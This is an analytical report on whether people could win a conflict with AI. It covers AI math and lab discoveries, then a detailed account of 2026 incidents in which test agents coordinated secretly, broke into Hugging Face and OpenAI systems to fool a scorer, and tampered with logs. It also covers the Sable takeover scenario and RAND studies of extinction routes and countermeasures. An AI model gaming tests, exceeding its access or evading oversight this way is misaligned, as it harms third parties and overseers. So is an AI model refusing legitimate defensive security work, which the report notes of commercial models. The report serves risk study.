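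Since then, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) has reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the published proof and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result is probably correct, but the computer did not check the published proof.

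### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover roughly 6% of them. The true share may be higher, because the company published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times (*OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

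*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the cost per published result would be about eleven times higher, which is still low by research standards. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the work while the model is unreleased, and the company published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

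About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. People have to check the other results by reading the papers, and the first errors turned up among them within a day. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that none of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

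Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, which seems sensible. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, because they would show much better what it can't do. Other mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought to ask some of the more specialised questions, and suspect that the model chose them itself. Scientific American asked OpenAI whether it had, but OpenAI didn't answer. If the model did choose them, it has some of the research judgement that Claude lacked in the NeurIPS experiment.

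Several later claims are harder to assess. On 26 October OpenAI said it had solved three more famous problems, and released the model's output for two of them. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. In November, Alpöge said he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, says that researchers have verified the proof, but not who they were or how they checked it.

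Even correct proofs can be very hard to follow. In the same article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says he doesn't know whether anyone understands OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, although it simplified his own work. This could matter in a conflict, because a hostile AI could use methods that its opponents couldn't follow.

An AI may also fail to recognize how its own results can be used. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing New Scientist, reports that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, found that one of OpenAI's proofs also settles a harder problem, which nobody had set the model. They noticed this only after OpenAI published the proof.

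### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean. On 23 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then asked how much of the discovery was Claude's (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

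A laboratory can test whether the enzymes do what Anthropic says, but that wouldn't show what Claude contributed, which depends on what the Copenhagen group already knew and what it told the model. Claude would have been a useful assistant if the group had supplied the central idea, but its part would be much more impressive if it had been given only measurements that nobody could explain.

A better test would be to ask a model for predictions about systems that nobody has studied, record the predictions, and then do the experiments. Until researchers have done this many times, the enzyme case is weak evidence that AI can make laboratory discoveries by itself. It is better evidence that AI can help people make them, and that ability could still make a system more dangerous if people kept supplying it with findings.

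### From a solved problem to a useful one

The Navier–Stokes result shows that a great discovery can be far from practical use, and knowing the proof would not make an army stronger. The equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the breakdown has no immediate practical consequences, according to Quanta Magazine.

Faster algorithms look more useful. One of the October papers concerns multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which takes up most of the computing AI models do. With the textbook method, doubling the width and height of the grids multiplies the work by eight. The new result would reduce that to about 4.8, but this figure applies to very large grids. A method whose work grows more slowly can still have so much overhead that it is no faster at the sizes people use. thezvi quotes a comment that nobody has yet found a case where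 the new method is faster in practice.

Cryptography is an exception to this gap between theory and use. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are hard to solve, and one of the results that SiliconANGLE describes relates to lattice cryptography, which underlies newer encryption standards. If a hostile system found a fast way to solve such a problem, it could start reading other people's messages as soon as it had written the software. It could also exploit security flaws in programs soon after finding them. An AI could use these discoveries soonest because it can test them on a computer in seconds or hours.

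New materials, medicines and machines take longer because someone has to make and test them.

### Whether experiments limit any intelligence

In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued against the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body ages just by reading everything scientists have published, because much of the necessary information isn't there. Someone has to do the experiments, and cells grow at their own pace however fast the scientist thinks.

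Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight of growing cells, treating patients and waiting for results. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need eight years. Self-driving cars, an example Narayanan and Kapoor use, faced the same kind of delay.

But a cleverer scientist could shorten those eight years in several ways, such as replacing experiments with calculation. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, often in minutes, while measuring the shape in a laboratory could take months. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. Calculation works best where scientists already know the laws or have plenty of data, so it helps less with something really new.

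A better scientist can also choose better experiments. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues trained a model on about 2,300 molecules they had tested on bacteria. They then used it to rank thousands of others and tested the 99 it ranked highest. About half stopped the bacteria from growing, a far higher share than among the molecules ranked lowest. The model saved a great deal of searching, but it couldn't shorten the safety tests any new drug needs.

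Running many experiments at once also helps an AI, but only if the results are interpreted correctly. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, partly because the automatic analysis had mistaken known compounds for new ones.

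Some discoveries can be made by combining published findings. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist who did no laboratory work, noticed that one set of papers described what fish oil does to blood and another described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

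AI is well suited to this kind of search. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that an OpenAI manager claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had instead found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. The false claim embarrassed OpenAI, but finding answers that a specialist has missed is valuable. Nobody knows how many useful discoveries remain to be found this way, and they may still need testing, as Swanson's idea did.

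Here is how much time some of these methods could save. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate materials and needs a week to test each one:

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One laboratory tests all 1,000 | About 19 years |
| One laboratory tests the 50 most promising | 50 weeks |
| A hundred laboratories test all 1,000 | 10 weeks |
| Fifty laboratories test the 50 most promising | 1 week |
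| Twenty tests, each designed from the result of the last | 20 weeks, with any number of laboratories |

The first four rows show that choosing well and working in parallel can save a great deal of time. The approaches in the second and fourth rows work only if the right material is among the 50. The last row is closer to how people develop a complicated machine, learning from each failure what to change next. More laboratories don't speed this up unless the designer can guess several steps ahead. So experiments do make some waiting unavoidable, but that doesn't mean progress would stay near its present speed.

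Estimates of how much AI could speed up science overall differ hugely. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal speed. He expects experiments to hold AI back at first and AI to gradually find ways around them. MIRI's imagined nation of scientists would think about a thousand times faster than that, though experiments would slow it down too. At Amodei's rate, a system would gain about five years of progress in a six-month conflict. That could be a serious advantage, but far smaller than a modern army's advantage over an eleventh-century one. To win within months by inventing new technology, an AI would need a much higher rate of progress, or discoveries that work through software alone.

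An AI at war with people would also have trouble using laboratories, because they need electricity, supplies and, for now, human staff, all of which people could withdraw. Before a conflict, people would have good reason to provide these, because new medicines and materials are worth a lot of money. An AI's most useful physical discoveries might therefore come from experiments that people willingly paid for before any conflict began.

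## Incidents with AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test found unknown flaws in real companies' software. Within days, about 700 of them had joined an attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation.

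### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

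OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks seem to have been impossible, because the flaw could not be used to break in. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck and still had a large budget kept trying things, including ways to cheat.

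On 8 July, some of the agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a service they all used to install software. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed this exchange from the messages and about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote while reasoning.

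OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% of them used this message board. But most of the agents that used it joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed online and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private data, and hundreds of other agents stopped working on their projects to join in. The agents gained administrator access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running a command on a Hugging Face machine. They took private data and four private code repositories.

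### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions, as Fortune (2026) had in July. Many agents probably wanted both. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. An AI classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully, so it is hard to be sure which motive was the main one.

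Hundreds of copies broke into a company to get round a check that OpenAI hadn't included. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. This fits Salvaggio's worry that copies think too much alike, since having more agents did not correct the mistake.

The attack is some of the best evidence for the motive step of the argument. Of the same 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in getting hold of login details or shared computer systems. Instrumental convergence predicts this, and the goal of a good test score was enough to produce it. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another avoided an action that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't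 trying to break things".

The conditions were unusual, though. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for improvising ways to communicate. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about a conflict, because companies run their newest and least restricted models internally first.

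### How well the copies worked together

The agents helped one another even though they had separate tasks and scores. One agent organised hundreds of others and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. When one hesitated, another told it that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of other agents.

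However, their interests hardly conflicted, because one agent's success took nothing away from the others, and many of the volunteers thought they had already failed. Nearly all of them also ran on the same model. Copies with opposed instructions would be a much harder test of cooperation.

The agents were also fairly disorganised. The list of messages grew so long that two agents separately thought of using mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signature without checking it. Another agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

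Wijk and colleagues find it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By 13 July, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer. But coordinating let them do some things that no single agent could. An agent normally learned nothing about the scorer, because its run ended when it submitted its work. With the board, it could arrange for information to reach the other agents after its run ended.

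### Cases at Anthropic, AISI and Medicare

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Break-ins of this kind are therefore not limited to models trained by OpenAI.

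The UK's AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs during its cyber testing, so they occurred in at most 19 runs, or fewer than one in six. Wijk and colleagues, citing AISI's report, mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

The other case began earlier, on 18 June, when OpenAI agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this only in August and reported it to Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

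### How long detection took

| Incident | Began | Noticed or disclosed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's software service | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, service taken offline on 5 July | 1 day to the alert, 9 days to effective action |
| Hugging Face attack, as seen by Hugging Face | 11 July | Agents locked out on 13 July | About 2 days |
| Hugging Face attack, as seen by OpenAI | 11 July | Traced to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days |
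| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April | Disclosed on 30 July | 3 to 4 months to disclosure |

The last delay is an upper limit on detection, because Anthropic could have known for some time before it told the public.

The company under attack, Hugging Face, noticed much sooner than the company running the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts. Hugging Face also used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first had refused to help, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, on its own machines. People who plan to defend themselves with AI should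 probably check beforehand that the model won't refuse the work.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, an alert from OpenAI's internal systems started an investigation that traced the attack to OpenAI's own test.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July. By early 8 July, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw.

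The alarm therefore worked on the second day, and most of the delay occurred because people didn't realise what it meant. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the monitoring would help much less with agents that didn't.

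At least 20% of these agents considered tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small experiments. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. They also made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read in their six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July. Information about the agents' later activity inside OpenAI comes mainly from the company itself.

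### What stopped the agents

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. People contained the attack, but the stop on 12 July, which was one of the events that weakened it most, may have been a coincidence.

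The agents kept working after they lost their coordinators. By 13 July another agent was directing work, and agents had regained administrator access to OpenAI's software service. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left there and used them to get administrator access again. Stopping one group of agents was therefore not enough while its keys remained where the next group could find them.

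OpenAI's alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents took control of more of OpenAI's research systems. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 29 July it found one more version running and shut that down too. It took OpenAI ten days from the alert to find them all, even though it owned the models and wanted them off.

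### Copying, self-improvement and resistance

OpenAI had launched all these copies itself, so many agents were running without any having to copy itself. OpenAI's technical report describes them taking login details, data and code, but does not describe any agent copying its own weights to another machine. That omission is weaker evidence against self-copying than a statement that OpenAI had looked for it and found none. Still, it suggests that agents with broad access to other computers and a strong reason to keep working won't necessarily try to replicate, even though some models can do so when told to in a controlled test.

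The incident closest to self-copying was a handover between two agents. The agent that started the message board was running low on budget when another agent arrived with the same task and much more budget left. The first agent sent its notes to the second, which took over the research. A project could therefore outlast any one agent, but only while OpenAI kept supplying new agents and the chips to run them.

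The agents improved their tools and their organisation over a few days, and shared the results. OpenAI does not report that any of them changed its own weights or trained a successor. OpenAI's training had made some of the bad behaviour more common, but people ran that training. We can therefore learn little about recursive self-improvement from this incident.

The agents also didn't put up much resistance when Hugging Face locked them out. One thought the error message meant the server was overloaded, and waited. Another reported to the board that a login no longer worked. But these agents don't seem to have realised that people had found them, so nobody learned what they would have done if they had known. The agents that got out after OpenAI's repairs in early July were new runs looking for a way round a barrier, rather than fighting the people who built it.

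One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The attack was unusually easy to study because the agents left tens of thousands of messages explaining how they were trying to get the test score they were after.

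## Scenario studies and expert judgement on whether people could win

Nobody has yet had to fight an AI system that was trying to defeat people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't trying to do that. Researchers who want to know how such a fight might end have to write scenarios, work out what each side could physically do, or ask experts what they think.

### The Sable scenario

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, makes the strongest case that people would lose. Part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable is an advanced reasoning model that a company called Galvanic has just finished training.

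Galvanic sets Sable to work overnight on some famous mathematical problems. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, Sable uses 200,000 chips for sixteen hours and thinks in more than a trillion vectors (long lists of numbers). If each vector were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all. During the night, Sable works out that it wants things Galvanic wouldn't approve of, and how to keep wanting them after the further training Galvanic has planned.

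This was a huge amount of thinking when the book came out. A year later, OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. If one vector represents about as much thinking as one token, Sable did only about nine times as much thinking in its night.

Galvanic then puts Sable to work for customers, and the copies secretly follow one plan. Sable gets its weights onto rented hardware, where it raises money and recruits people. It puts off making itself much cleverer because it can't be sure that a smarter successor would want the same things. Later it secretly releases an engineered disease. People turn to AI for treatments and to robots for the work the sick and dead can no longer do, so Sable ends up with more chips and an industry that needs fewer people. It becomes superintelligent only after this, and then uses new technology to finish taking over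 the planet.

Copying matters most in the middle of the story, and self-improvement near the end. Sable needs new science twice, for the disease and for the final technology.

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events for the book's story about an AI called Sable ("Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?"). They say Galvanic, the company that built Sable, could have told it to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have skipped the escape and the recruiting. They compare such a leap to the morning in August 1945 when the world heard about the atomic bomb.

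This makes Yudkowsky and Soares's case hard to argue with. If a reader finds a weak step in the plan, they can answer that a superintelligence would think of a better one. You can be sure that a strong chess program will beat you without knowing which moves it will play. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The word "unfalsifiable" is partly fair, since no event before the catastrophe would clearly prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. But people can still test whether AI has the abilities that the story requires, as Palisade did with self-copying.

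The chess comparison also leaves out differences in what each side starts with. Both players start a chess game with the same pieces, and a good player can beat a much stronger program that starts without its queen. To know who would win a conflict with AI, we need to know each side's starting resources as well as how clever it is. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that preparation could help a little. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* suggests that DNA laboratories could check orders for anything known to be dangerous, and that much better internet security would leave AIs fewer places to hide. Yudkowsky and Soares think these measures fall far short of what would be needed.

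### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to describe one. They examined what an AI would physically have to do to kill everyone and whether it could, but not whether it would try.

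RAND's study compared what each of three known dangers could do with what killing everyone would require. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls it a wargame, but nobody played against an opponent.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that even detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. The explosions could not irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

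RAND's team found a pandemic harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore also have to find communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

The third danger was deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The team concluded that enough of these gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but that someone would have to produce enormous quantities of them without being stopped.

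In all three cases, the AI would have to aim to cause human extinction, control the relevant machinery, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that killing everyone would be very hard, though not completely impossible. That is a reasonable summary, but the report is less reassuring. According to The Sociable, the team called the gases a true extinction threat that could refute its own hypothesis, though it admitted that it wasn't clear what AI would contribute. The team also noted that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so each would need to achieve less.

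The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that a superintelligence needn't keep to the three methods RAND's researchers thought of. This is true, but the objection has the same weakness as the chess comparison, because no study of known methods could answer it.

The reply's other, better objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940. By the reply's calculation, taking control of the country required killing about 0.01% of its people. An AI in control would then have plenty of time to bring about extinction by any means it liked.

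The 0.01% figure is too low as a general guide. It leaves out the soldiers who died in the four days of fighting before the bombing, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already taken much of the country. They also got their country back in 1945 because other countries kept fighting. The example is more worrying for a worldwide conflict, since nobody outside would be left to free the losers.

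RAND's finding can't show whether people could win, because 800,000 scattered survivors would not control anything. The study does weaken the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that "everyone dies", since an AI that had already won would have to do a great deal more work to kill everyone.

### Emergency measures once copies are widespread

Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025) considers how people could fight back against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens them on a large scale. He chose three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and by itself, with effects worldwide.

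| Measure | What it would cost people | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth, to damage electronics | Widespread damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation because it would look like a first strike | Buildings weaken the pulse, nobody can be sure of the effect beforehand, and exposing a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions |
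| Shutting down the internet | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, traffic control and industry | The internet has no central switch, and a capable AI might find other routes |
| Releasing AI programs that take computing power from the rogue AI or delete it | Unintended damage, and the risk of losing control of these programs too | A program that people can reliably control may be too restricted to beat one that they can't |

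Even a successful internet shutdown would only stop an AI's copies from spreading and coordinating. Each copy could keep running where it was, and people would have to find every one without using the internet.

Vermeer thinks the AI programs are the most likely to work, though nobody has built any for this purpose. Their main advantage is that people could run them openly in large data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to machines it could break into. He concludes that none of the three measures is reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis.

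His study covers the hardest version of the problem. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and anything that would need long negotiations between countries. He also assumed that the AI could already survive without human maintainers. An AI that still needed them, or that ran at only a few known sites, would be easier to stop.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds local and international measures. He suggests starting with closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems, then shutting down networks and computing centres, and cutting power and production only if the alternative is even worse. After stopping the AI this way, people would still have to remove any dormant copies from their devices, or the conflict would start again when the power came back on. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in July, when it missed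 one version of the research model it was shutting down.

The harm a shutdown would cause also affects whether anyone would order it. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power, so that leaders know their people could get through one. He thinks these preparations might also deter an AI from attacking by making its victory less certain. They would be useful even if no AI ever attacked, because storms and ordinary cyberattacks also cause power cuts.

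Leaders would also have to know what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. RAND told them only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. That delay is realistic, since OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A government that blamed another country in the meantime might use its emergency measures against the wrong opponent.

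### Why AI still needs people

The main objection to the argument that people would lose is that AI can't keep itself running. Its chips need electricity and cooling, power stations need fuel and staff, and someone has to make replacement parts. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, production and robots. People still build and maintain all five. RAND's team wrote that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

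How long an AI would last without people would depend on what failed first. If a tenth of its working chips broke each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have about half of them after six and a half years, so people couldn't count on the chips wearing out quickly. Electricity is a tighter limit, because a gas-fired power station would probably stop within days or weeks without deliveries and staff. A small site with its own solar panels and batteries might keep going for years, but it could run far fewer copies of the AI.

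An AI that killed everyone today would therefore probably destroy most of itself too. This is a strong argument against sudden extermination, at least by an AI that wants to survive, but a weaker one against losing control, because an AI that needs people can rule them instead.

The objection also assumes that people could stop working for the AI. Workers would first have to know that they were supporting it, and cutting off its electricity might also cut off hospitals and homes. In much of occupied Europe during the Second World War, people kept the power stations running because residents needed the electricity as much as the occupiers did. Countries that relied on AI to run their hospitals, banks and armies would find it even harder to cut its power, particularly if they thought a rival country would keep its own AI switched on.

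### Robot factories and human helpers

An AI could stop needing human workers if robots did their jobs. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on the self-improvement estimates, describe how AI and robots could cause rapid industrial growth, which they call an "industrial explosion". AIs first tell human workers how to produce more, then robots build factories that make more robots, and finally very small machines take over the building. They think that robot factories using roughly today's physical technology could double about once a year, and that better technology would speed this up.

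Doubling once a year is slow for a war. An AI that had 10,000 robots and needed 100 million to replace the workers it depends on would take about 13 years to reach that number. If companies had already made 10 million robots for ordinary customers, and the AI could take control of them, it would take a little over three. So a great deal depends on how many robots people have built before the conflict starts. RAND has begun to study this too. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) treat progress in robotics and in the most advanced AI as converging trends that people should prepare for.

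A sceptic can reply that the real limit is the parts robots can't make, rather than the number of robots. An industry that makes 99% of its own parts still stops when it runs out of the other 1%. Advanced chips would probably be among the last parts that robots learned to make without people, because chip factories depend on specialised suppliers in many countries. Even a very intelligent system would have to test new machinery, which takes time. But an AI could put off the need to make chips by collecting them in advance. At the failure rate in the example above, its stock would last for years if it could keep the chips powered and repaired.

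An AI could also get people to do the work. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests in its reply that an AI might hire people with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, or spread stories that made people unwilling to resist.

Payment works best for jobs that a few people can do without knowing much about the client, such as renting servers. Running a national power grid takes a large workforce, which would soon find out whom it was working for. Governments could block the AI's payments and arrest its helpers. Helpers who joined for the money might also switch sides for more.

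Persuasion could last longer if the AI had something valuable to offer. A government losing a war might accept an AI's help on almost any terms, much as the Tlaxcalans sided with Cortés. The AI would then have power stations, as well as soldiers and laws to protect its data centres, without needing any robots. The dependence objection looks stronger than it is because people usually imagine all humans on one side and machines on the other.

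### Before and after AI can maintain its own hardware

As long as AI needs people to repair and power its hardware, it can't easily replace what it loses. If people shut down a data centre, the copies elsewhere can't build another without human help. Waiting then favours people, provided they can endure the shutdown for longer than the AI can keep its remaining machines running. The two sides may still prefer to bargain, but the AI's dependence would give people leverage.

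People would probably win a long conflict at this stage if most of them knew about it and governments acted together. Winning could mean months without the internet and, in some places, without electricity, which would kill many people. People could also lose if an AI got control of weapons or of services they couldn't live without, because they might surrender before its hardware began to fail.

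Once AI can maintain and expand its own industry, waiting favours the AI. Suppose its industry doubles every year. If people destroy 40% of it at the end of each year, it still grows 20% a year. To make it shrink, people would have to destroy more than half of it every year while defending their own factories and farms. An attack that would have ended the conflict if made a few years earlier would only delay the AI.

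Gruetzemacher separates conflicts after which people could regain control only with extreme losses from those after which they could not regain it at all. A conflict with an AI that depends on people mostly belongs in the first group, and one with a self-sufficient AI could easily belong in the second. He hopes that people can keep more conflicts in the first group by building in limits that no amount of intelligence can get around, such as physical power cut-off switches that only people can operate.

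The change between the two periods would be gradual. Robots might replace broken servers years before they could run a mine or make a chip. Governments could measure the change by estimating how many power stations, mines and data centres would still be working after a month without staff. Today, probably very few would.

Sable's plan is riskiest before it has enough robots. It releases the disease while it still needs human workers, so it would be in serious trouble if people found out who was responsible and shut down the data centres. It succeeds because people don't find out, and because they build the robots for it. Its success would be much less convincing if people detected the attack early.

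### What experts expect

In September 2026, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published a paper about AI automating its own development. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that in one of the paper's scenarios, a year's progress takes only weeks. The researchers estimate that once AI can do research as well as experts, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

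They also say that an intelligence explosion is far from certain, since a shortage of computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. They ask for compulsory incident reporting, independent evaluators, and ways to pause some AI work. Their main warning is that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". That supports the idea that a late response could fail, but it isn't a prediction that people would lose a war.

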